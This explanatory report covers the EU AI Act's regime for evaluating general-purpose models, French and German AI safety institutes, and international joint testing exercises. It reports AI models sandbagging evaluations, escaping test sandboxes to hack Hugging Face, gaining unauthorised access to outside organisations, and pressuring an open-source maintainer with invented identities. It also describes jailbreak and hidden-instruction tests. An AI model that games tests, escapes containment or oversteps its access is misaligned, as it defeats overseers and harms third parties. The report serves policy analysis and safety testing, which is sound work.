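# National AI safety institutes, member states and the EU's evaluation of general-purpose AI

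## Who may evaluate general-purpose AI under EU law

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. In the European Union, these models are governed by the AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024. The Act gives the European Commission alone the power to supervise them, which it does through a department called the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, examine it and fine a provider that refuses. No member state can do this on its own authority. Several European governments have teams that can test models, or are building them, but the Act links their expertise only loosely to the Commission's power. France has INESIA, Germany decided to set up DE-AISI in June 2026, and the UK, outside the Union, runs its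 AI Security Institute.

Evaluation means testing a model to learn what it can do, what harm it could cause and whether its provider meets its duties. In the simplest kind, testers with the same access as a customer send tasks through an application programming interface (API) and score the answers. This method misses a good deal. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, cites METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. METR called its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance on a test, which METR could not have detected without seeing the model's internal reasoning. Uuk also distinguishes what a model can do with its safeguards off from the risk that remains with them on. A regulator who sees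 only the version on sale learns about the remaining risk but may miss what the model can do without safeguards.

### Models and systems

The Act distinguishes a model from the product built around it. People use the product, which the Act calls an AI system, such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications. National regulators called market surveillance authorities check most systems in their own countries, while the Commission supervises the underlying models. As a working test, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. Providers of those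 models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a simplification law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved supervision of more AI systems from national authorities to the Commission. Its recitals also confirm that only the Commission has authority over general-purpose models. Previously, the Commission's AI Office supervised a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model. Now the two developers need only belong to the same corporate group. The Commission also supervises AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Some exceptions remain, mainly where a sector has its own regulator. The Commission therefore supervises both a developer's own chatbot and the model it runs on, while the national authority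 still supervises a start-up's legal assistant built on the same model.

### The Commission's powers, step by step

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. As Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, the Act covers anyone who places such a model on the Union market, whether they are based inside or outside the Union.

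Enforcement normally starts with a request under Article 91, which allows the Commission to ask a provider for the documentation that the Act requires it to keep and for any further information the Commission needs to judge compliance. Before making the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on either of two grounds. First, it may test whether the provider meets its duties if the information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to tell. Second, it may investigate the dangers of a model with systemic risk, without first exhausting requests for documents. It may do so "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts, so an alert is a typical trigger but not a condition. On both grounds, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, in which each member state has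 a representative, but it does not need the Board's consent.

Article 93 sets out the corrective measures available to the Commission. It may ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, and it may restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn or recalled. But it can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

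Article 101 enforces these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can also be fined for refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers. Uuk found that the Act mentions periodic penalties, which accumulate until a company complies, but gives no grounds, procedure or ceiling for imposing them on model providers. The AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises, since the simplification law provides for on-site inspections and periodic penalties. For that reason, an investigator might well investigate a model through its provider's own chatbot.

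### The rules on access and outside experts

Article 92 left the details to a later act. The Commission published a draft in March 2026 and adopted the final text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the enforcement powers took effect.

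The regulation defines access broadly. The Act mentions APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means"; the regulation explicitly lists model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. Access may be as extensive as anything the provider gives its own employees. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. But each access decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and a deadline.

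The Commission can do the testing itself or appoint independent experts, and it can find those experts in several ways:

- It can publish a call for expressions of interest and keep a standing list, from which it may pick without a further procedure.
- It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.
- It can buy the work through the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

Under the text of the regulation, staff of a national institute could qualify. The independence criteria cover ties to AI providers, including shared ownership, management, personnel or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous twelve months. They do not cover ties to governments. The wording about ownership and governance fits an organisation at least as well as a person, so an institute itself might be appointed. A testing agreement with a developer could still be an obstacle, because the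 Commission must take such contracts into account, though the regulation does not make them an automatic bar. Appointed experts also owe the Commission confidentiality, so a national official could not freely share the findings with a ministry at home.

The final rules on experts are stricter than the draft. Experts must now declare conflicts of interest, a requirement Uuk had complained was missing, and the Commission may end an appointment if serious doubts arise about an expert's independence. Uuk's submission also asked for a twelve-month ban on joining a provider after an evaluation and a duty to publish summary findings, but neither appears in the articles on evaluations. The final rules give companies at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. The draft gave them 14, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

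The regulation's provision on interim measures looks open to legal challenge. In urgent cases, it lets the Commission order such measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if the Commission sees a likely infringement and a risk of serious damage. The 2024 Act's own articles on supervising models do not mention interim measures, which would give a provider subject to them an obvious ground of appeal.

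### What a member state can set in motion

Member states can influence an evaluation through seats, requests and advisers, but they cannot direct it. The AI Board is the most political of these channels. Its members hear about a planned evaluation before it starts and can object, suggest tests or offer staff. The Board can also adopt opinions on its own initiative. The Commission may go ahead regardless of these views, or may decline to start an evaluation.

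Article 88(2) provides a more direct route. It lets a market surveillance authority ask the Commission to use its powers over a model where that is necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its own tasks. The Act sets no deadline for an answer. Under the simplification law, when a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a system under the Office's exclusive supervision, the Office has four months to announce that it will act or explain why not. The recital that introduces this deadline refers only to systems, so a request about a model as such still has no deadline.

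Article 75, as adopted in 2024, provides a narrower route for an authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model. The authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The recitals of the simplification law do not mention this route, but another part of that law delays the duties on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, authorities have few investigations in which they could use it.

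The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the scientific panel on 1 June. The panel has 60 experts, at most three from any one country, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. Most work in academia, and some work in organisations linked to the public sector. National authorities may ask the panel to support their enforcement work, and a 2025 regulation on the panel's workings, published on EUR-Lex, requires the AI Office to provide the practical means for such requests. The simplification law changes the fees so that a member state may have to pay, but no more than the Commission would.

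Under Article 90, the panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or qualifies as a systemic-risk model. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs a simple majority, while one third of the members can authorise a request for information through a rapporteur. An alert allows the Commission to use all its powers, including evaluation, but the Commission decides whether to use them. A government cannot order an alert, and panel members may not take instructions from anyone.

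Article 84 requires the Commission to designate Union testing support structures, which are laboratories that can test and give independent technical advice at the request of the Board, the Commission or a market surveillance authority. Their tasks come from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance of products, under which the Commission may designate a member state's public laboratory. A national AI institute could therefore conceivably be designated. This would give it work and standing, but the right to demand a model's weights would stay with the Commission.

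### A worked example

A market surveillance authority that suspects a model of guiding users through breaking into company networks can test the public version as an ordinary customer and ask its national institute or cybersecurity agency to judge the answers. These tests may show that the model gives dangerous help, but they will not show what it could do without safeguards. The authority cannot compel the provider to hand over test records or a less restricted version.

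If the suspicious answers come from the developer's own chatbot, the AI Office supervises both the chatbot and the model, and the authority has to file a request and wait up to four months for a reply. If they come from another company's coding assistant, the authority can investigate the assistant directly. But a coding assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk under the Act, so the authority would have few specific duties to enforce and could not use the Article 75 procedure to learn about the model.

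The authority's remaining option is a request under Article 88(2). It must show that it needs the Commission's help for its own tasks, but those tasks mostly concern AI systems, so a suspicion about the model alone is a weak basis for a request. Even a request that meets this condition can go unanswered.

If the Commission takes up the case and the model has systemic risk, the AI Office can consult the Board and go straight to testing. A smaller model is harder to test, because its provider's duties cover matters such as documentation and copyright, and the provider doesn't breach them if the model gives dangerous cyber help. The Commission would first have to designate the model as one with systemic risk, perhaps after an alert from the panel. It would then have to issue an access decision, find experts and run the test, and Article 92 sets no time limit for these steps. The article also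 doesn't require the Commission to send the results to the authority that raised the concern.

An authority in a hurry would probably do better to work informally, by showing its test results to the AI Office, briefing its country's member of the Board and asking the panel for advice at the same time. The formal request would then mainly put the matter on record.

### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

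The team that would run an evaluation is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in late July. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, writing before the powers took effect, counted 40 people working on AI safety. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but they are similar in scale. Under the simplification law's recitals, the Commission should give the Office adequate staff, including enough permanent experts, but "without prejudice" to the budget, so the number depends on budget negotiations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported that by October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

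The Office nevertheless started quickly. Its first formal requests date from 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler found the requests more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested, and noted extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

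The AI Office then sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stan described this as an attempt to cheat on the evaluation the models were taking. Also during testing, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office judged them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the Office's first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In Dublin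 five days later, she listed external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used as further topics.

It is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still at that stage. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports the positions. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption clearly covers both cases, and calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one put into service. An unnamed Commission official partly agreed, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but argued that the Act applies once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as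 happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping a lab.

Scannell's reading of the exemption is more natural, but Article 55 gives the Commission some support. It requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "development" as well as from sale and use. That wording would support a case about how a company manages its risks. People familiar with the matter described a possible charge of this kind to Bloomberg, for failing to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 offers less support if the model that escaped had never been on the market, because the duty applies to models the Act already covers.

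The answer matters for testing as much as for fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, described the new powers as allowing evaluation before release. If Scannell is right, the Commission can insist on an evaluation only once the model is on sale, when some of the harm may already be done. Earlier access would depend on the developer's goodwill, as it did before August, when Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model. A national institute that tests by agreement needs no statutory power, so it loses nothing if the exemption is wide.

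At a special meeting on 9 October, the scientific panel discussed the incidents, the monitoring of models and the prospect of AI that improves itself. Its experts told Virkkunen that leading labs were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported. The Commission has moved more slowly. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission could test a model before opening proceedings, because the July regulation allows it to use its investigative powers first.

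## The French and German institutes

INESIA and DE-AISI can study models, test them when developers agree and advise their governments, but only the Commission can order a developer to give access to a model. France formed INESIA in January 2025 from four existing bodies. Germany's DE-AISI began work in August 2026 as a provisional arrangement between two federal agencies, and the government has not yet decided what form the permanent institute will take.

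### INESIA

Two government offices steer INESIA, according to LNE (2025). One is the SGDSN, the secretariat that coordinates defence and security policy for the prime minister. The other is the DGE, the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. France 2030, a state investment programme, supports the institute, and four members do the technical work:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, knows how attackers break into computer systems and how to stop them.
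- Inria, the national research institute for digital science, contributes research on AI.
- LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, measures how well AI systems perform.
- PEReN, a government team of data scientists, gives technical help to the authorities that regulate digital platforms.

By early 2025, LNE had been evaluating AI systems for over 15 years and had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations, covering language processing, image processing and robotics. Much of this work must predate ChatGPT. The same habits of careful measurement apply to general-purpose models, but testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack takes other skills, which ANSSI is more likely to have.

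The French government created no new legal entity for INESIA, and the four members remain separate organisations. If the Commission wanted French testers for an evaluation, it would therefore probably have to appoint one of the members or some of their staff. LNE could face questions about its independence because it also offers companies help with the AI Act.

INESIA's three missions are to evaluate the reliability and performance of models, to secure advanced models, and to support regulation. The last most clearly distinguishes it from DE-AISI. A French authority investigating an AI product may be able to get technical help from INESIA's members, including PEReN, which exists largely to provide such help.

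### Germany's decision

Germany promised to support AI safety institutes in May 2024, when it endorsed a statement of intent at the AI summit in Seoul. It took more than two years to found its own, as Pralle, Frei and colleagues point out in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026). Kira, a nonprofit centre for AI risks, had been campaigning for one since March 2025, according to *AI Security Institute* (2025), its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register. A group of researchers proposed a design in October 2025.

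Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model adept at finding flaws in software, made the matter urgent in Germany, where people began to debate whether attackers could use it against the country's financial system. Wählisch (2026) writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that this debate brought the idea of an institute to wider attention. In *Deutsches AI Security Institut* (2026), the digital industry association Bitkom also drew on Mythos to argue that the federal government lacked a detailed enough picture of what the most advanced models can do.

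On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided to set up the institute. According to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, DE-AISI is to analyse the capabilities and risks of modern models, work with similar bodies abroad and develop common standards with them. The council wanted above all to know how advanced models affect Germany's cybersecurity.

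The institute's first phase is a small "nucleus" that draws on two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA). A spokesperson for the digital ministry said in early August that the nucleus was already working. The institute formally started in Berlin on 31 August, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). The BSI handles cybersecurity and the BNetzA handles safety more broadly, according to invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). Together they study what leading models can do in cyberattacks and, increasingly, the risk that people lose control of powerful systems.

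Several other places had wanted to host the institute. Saarland offered to cover its rent for a time and pointed to the AI and cybersecurity research centres in Saarbrücken. Bavaria campaigned for Munich. The government chose Berlin for the first phase to keep the institute close to the ministries it advises. It has not yet said where the second phase will be based.

### An unsettled remit

The digital ministry has announced that DE-AISI will grow in size and scope in the second phase. It is to assess the opportunities of advanced models as well as the risks, and to share security findings with business and civil society. The ministry has not said what the limits of this wider remit are.

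Bitkom wants the German institute to cover only offensive cyber capabilities, misuse of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. It would leave labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to the authorities that already deal with them. Wählisch reports that researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want the institute to look at privacy, ethics and human oversight too, and at the use of AI in workplaces, hospitals and policing. Bitkom has an interest in a narrow remit, since its members include nearly all the large global technology companies, whose products a broad institute would examine. Its list is still more realistic for a body that has only begun to form. Germany already has data protection authorities, but until this year it had no institute dedicated to testing frontier models.

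It is also undecided which models DE-AISI would evaluate. Pralle and colleagues argue that an institute concerned with national security should look beyond the general-purpose models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. They give the example of genome language models, which learn from DNA sequences instead of text and could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Such a model might fall outside the Commission's remit altogether, because the Commission's working test for a general-purpose model includes the ability to generate language. DE-AISI could therefore evaluate models that the AI Office does not. Pralle and colleagues also warn against defining frontier AI so broadly that the institute loses focus.

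They expect the uncertainty itself to do damage, because a developer deciding whether to show DE-AISI an unreleased model will want to know whether the institute is a scientific partner or a body that may later move towards regulation.

### The case for a state-owned company

Digital minister Karsten Wildberger wants "top expertise from world-class experts", but DE-AISI would struggle to attract such people on ordinary public-sector pay. German budget law generally bars organisations that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pay for AI safety specialists has risen by 45% since 2023, according to an industry report by the payroll platform Rise that Pralle and colleagues cite.

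The proposal would make DE-AISI a limited liability company (GmbH) wholly owned by the federal government. The precedent is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which funds high-risk projects and has its own statute. SPRIND differs from an ordinary federal body in two ways that would suit DE-AISI. It can decide for itself to pay above the federal scale where there are compelling reasons, so it can close contracts quickly. It can also carry over 30% of its yearly federal allocation into later years and move the money between approved purposes. A testing institute would need that budgetary freedom because its priorities can change within weeks of a new model's release.

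Bitkom also favours a GmbH, with a statute that would exempt it from the pay rule and eventually make access to classified material possible. It asks for at least €100 million over the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that, roughly the UK institute's budget. Another proposal in the German debate is for €60 million a year. Bitkom wants the money released in stages as the institute hires top experts. This makes sense because recruitment will be the institute's main difficulty, but candidates may hesitate to join before the money is certain.

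Making the institute a company would achieve little by itself. Pralle and colleagues accept that the flexibility depends on what parliament writes into the statute, and they leave open whether a public authority could obtain the same exemptions. A company would not automatically be independent either. As sole shareholder, the government would appoint the director and could issue instructions. Wählisch notes that the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute in 2025 and shifted its mission towards national security, innovation and competitiveness. He recommends stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings, and a statute for a GmbH could guarantee both. In July 2026 the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's legal structure.

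### Why DE-AISI does not regulate

Because the Commission regulates general-purpose models, the German government had few regulatory powers to give the institute. Germany has given the BNetzA most of the supervision of AI systems, while sector regulators keep their own fields. The financial regulator BaFin, for instance, remains responsible for AI in finance, according to the summary of the government's bill in KI Bundesverband's *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026). A DE-AISI with regulatory powers would have duplicated the BNetzA's work on products without gaining any authority over the models those products use.

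National security gives Germany a separate reason to have an institute. Each member state remains responsible for its own national security, whereas the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the Union market. A model could leave German power stations or banks exposed without much effect on the rest of the Union, and the AI Office would have little reason to study that risk.

Supporters of a non-regulatory institute mainly argue that developers would trust it more. The most useful tests need an unreleased model or a version without safeguards, which developers must hand over voluntarily. Supporters say developers will do so more readily if the institute cannot fine them for what it finds. Their main example is the UK institute, which has no regulatory powers and has tested several models before release. But Bitkom itself says companies let the British institute in because its researchers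 are good enough to find problems that the companies want to know about. If that is the main reason, DE-AISI will get little access until it has hired such people, whatever its mandate.

DE-AISI's present set-up also weakens the argument. The BSI has enforcement powers in information security, and the BNetzA is the central authority for AI systems. A developer might fear that the BNetzA would use what it learned through DE-AISI to ask the Commission to act against the model. Pralle and colleagues raise this concern and suggest that DE-AISI should give the two agencies only general findings about risks, and nothing confidential about a particular developer. This will be hard to do as long as the two agencies themselves make up the institute.

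Critics object that companies can refuse access when giving it is voluntary. Wählisch points out that the UK institute can identify a dangerous capability but cannot necessarily make a company strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. An institute that criticises a developer too sharply also risks losing access to its next model. Companies can mention government testing in their reports without saying what the testers found. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which ten companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed in November 2026, adds little protection. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines, and Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

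A foreign government can also cut off access. Days after the council's decision in June, German interior minister Alexander Dobrindt responded to a US decision to block access to Anthropic models that are good at finding software vulnerabilities. Dobrindt warned that without a role in shaping such technology "we could very quickly find ourselves among the victims", as DPA's *Minister* (2026) reports. DE-AISI's good relations with a developer would not help in such a case. The Commission might not get access either, since its powers are in doubt where a company has not put a model on the Union market.

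The objection shows that Germany cannot rely on voluntary access alone, but it is not a reason to make DE-AISI a regulator, because Germany could not have given it the power to compel access. The institute can seek early access by agreement, and the Commission can use its legal powers once a model is on sale.

For this to work, DE-AISI must be able to share its findings with the Commission, and Germany has not settled how. Wählisch asks which authority could demand corrective action after a serious finding, and when the BSI, the BNetzA or the AI Office would have to become involved. His concern is in tension with the separation that Pralle and colleagues recommend. If DE-AISI never passes on details about a named model, developers may trust it more, but the AI Office will have to rediscover any danger the institute found. Each access agreement could instead keep ordinary results confidential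 but require the institute to report a short list of severe dangers to the AI Office. Some developers would refuse such terms, but those who accepted would know in advance what the institute would report.

DE-AISI will also have to keep its tests from causing harm. In July 2026, AI agents that the UK institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The institute had given the agents internet access and not actively monitored them, though its own team discovered the behaviour and made it public. Wählisch recommends that DE-AISI monitor its tests continuously, limit outside connections and let an independent body review serious incidents.

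### The partnership with France

Germany and France agreed to cooperate on AI safety and security at their joint council of ministers on 17 July 2026, six weeks before DE-AISI's formal start. Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* reports that INESIA and DE-AISI will work with ministries in both countries. According to n-tv's *Deutschland und Frankreich stärken Technologiebündnis* (2026), the two governments also want to work more closely on space, nuclear fusion and quantum technology, and present this as a way to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty.

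The two institutes have complementary strengths. INESIA's members have long experience of measurement and include a large research institute, while DE-AISI can draw on the BSI's knowledge of cyberattacks. A joint test of an unreleased model would still need the developer's consent.

Their different mandates could make that consent harder to obtain. A developer may trust DE-AISI because it does not regulate, but INESIA's missions include support for regulation. The developer would want to know whether results that DE-AISI shares with INESIA could reach a French authority. The institutes would therefore need a common confidentiality rule before they exchanged findings about a named model.

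The digital ministry's spokesperson said in August that DE-AISI was holding exchanges with the AI Office, as well as with France and the UK. These exchanges do not give DE-AISI a formal role in the Commission's evaluations. The German government says the institute complements the AI Act's system of supervision.

### Other member states

Few member states have a comparable institute. Bitkom listed nine countries with one in June 2026, and France was the only EU member among them. Wählisch's list from September differs slightly and counts the EU itself, but France is again the only member state that already had one. DE-AISI brings the number to two.

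Spain's AESIA is a market surveillance authority rather than a third AI safety institute, although it is a public agency devoted entirely to AI. It has power over companies whose AI systems break the law in Spain. An AI safety institute studies the models themselves, including some that are not yet on sale, and usually has no power to punish anyone. The AI Act requires every member state to have a market surveillance authority, but not an AI safety institute.

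Some countries have struggled even to name their national authorities, which they were required to do by 2 August 2025. In April 2026, Austrian members of parliament asked why their government had still named none, and Chancellor Stocker (2026) answered in June.

A government without an institute can ask its cybersecurity agency to test the public version of a model, but it depends on the AI Office for deeper testing and largely on institutes abroad for advance warning about unreleased models. Pralle and colleagues say that even Germany will still depend substantially on what foreign partners are willing to share until DE-AISI is fully built. Smaller states are in a weaker position because they have less to offer in return. They also have no specialised team to work out how a dangerous model would affect their own hospitals or power grids, and the AI Office is unlikely to do this for them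 because it focuses on the Union market.

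## Testing models with other countries and with the UK

The Commission and some national institutes also work with testers outside the Union, mainly through an international network of ten members that ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The network's UK member, the AI Security Institute, often gets access to models before release, but it appears to have no agreement of its own with the AI Office.

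### How the Network works

On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the countries as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met six months later in San Francisco. Kenya joined the network without having signed in Seoul, but Germany and Italy, both signatories, did not join. Germany's lack of an institute can't fully explain its absence, because France joined two months before it announced its own institute, INESIA.

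The Commission, represented by the AI Office, and France hold separate seats. French testers can contribute a benchmark or run a test without going through the Commission. The other 26 member states have no seats of their own.

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) says its members plan to advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, build common practices for testing it, find shared ways to interpret the results, and involve countries at all levels of development. Each member has discretion over nearly all of this. Their work on testing "may include" joint exercises, and they share results "as appropriate". No member has to disclose a finding or accept another's. The Network has no power over developers, so it cannot obtain a model that its members could not get themselves.

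In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a response to the pace of AI development. The new focus on measurement probably also makes cooperation easier, because governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to run a test. However, NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote that its AI institute, CAISI, would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

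Members finished their first guidance document in time for a 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and drawing out a model's full ability. INESIA added a paper on testing with limited resources, which recommends first settling what decision a test will inform, then starting with light tests and going deeper only if they find something. The AI Office's small evaluation team could use that advice. The members' next guidance will focus on AI agents, programs that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps.

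### The pilot on Llama

In October and November 2024, testers from the US, UK and Singapore ran Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, on three public benchmarks. The other members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, including the Commission, gave input and discussed the results. The network (2024) called the exercise a proof of concept and acknowledged that models had already nearly mastered two of the benchmarks.

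One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Singapore's testers initially measured 89.9% correct answers, while the British measured 94.8% and the Americans 96.4%. The teams compared their code and transcripts and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answers and to the limits they had set on the length of the model's reasoning. After they fixed this, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

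The scores also differed on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The model scored 73.3 in the British test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the American one. The American testers had told the model to reason step by step and had refined their instructions, while the other two teams had used basic ones. No bug explained the gap. If a regulator had set a danger threshold of 80 on a test like this, the choice of instructions could have decided whether the model crossed it.

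The American team also tested the model in 14 languages with a third benchmark, MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, though the testers had given it worked examples only in English. Members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

### Ten languages in Paris

For the Paris summit in February 2025, members tested whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from three existing datasets. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language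 checked its grades.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. Safeguards were strongest against intellectual property violations and weakest against jailbreaks. In several languages, including Cantonese and Telugu, the models gave a warning and then provided part of the harmful instructions anyway. An automatic grader can easily misjudge such an answer, and Vij and colleagues concluded that people still need to check the grades. The results come from a single run per language and, for most languages, very few human reviewers.

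The UK also ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and on a French cybersecurity benchmark with 13,000 prompts. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The Commission helped to analyse the results but did not run the tests. Members had agreed on their instructions beforehand and all used Inspect, the UK institute's open-source software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) reported that this saved time compared with the pilot.

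### Agents, and the AI Office as a tester

The AI Office took a larger part in the exercise on agents. It was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Members published the exercise's results when they met in Vancouver in July 2025.

Singapore led a separate set of tests on fraud and leaks of private information, in English and eight other languages. Some of the 156 tasks per language openly asked the agent to commit a crime, while others hid a malicious instruction in material the agent would read during a harmless task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for a larger closed model and 23% for a smaller open one.

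These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. The agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian testers suspected that this was because the agents were less able to follow them in Farsi. The testers expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of it improves. France tried a different grading prompt, in which it also asked whether tools had failed, which would help to separate safe behaviour from incompetence.

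For the cybersecurity tests, the UK institute, the AI Office and Australia ran two unnamed open models on Cybench and Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They gave each model ten attempts per task, then changed one setting at a time. Most changes, including new instructions and the removal of a tool, made no significant difference. Doubling the text a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, also hardly helped.

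Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the models. That model's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15. The detailed results show this was Model E, although the summary of findings names Model F.

Errors in the test setup caused some of the failures. Seah and colleagues found signs of problems in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of the other's. One task gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. More capable models might have worked around such problems, but the scores probably understate what these two could do.

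After the pilot, members concluded that small differences in method can have a large effect. But in the agent tests, many of the changes had little effect, and one affected only a single model. Testers therefore need to test their settings on each model before relying on a score. If the AI Office ever bases a fine on a test, the company's lawyers will examine these details, so the Office has good reason to practise with other testers first.

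None of the three exercises was meant to establish whether a model is safe. The members said in Paris that their results did not indicate whether a system was unsafe or fit for release. The exercises used mostly open models and public benchmarks, though France supplied an internal benchmark for Paris and Kenya wrote new tasks for the agent tests. The two later reports do not show which model got which result. The members appear to have run no joint exercise since July 2025, and today's leading models are far more capable than those they tested.

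### The UK institute

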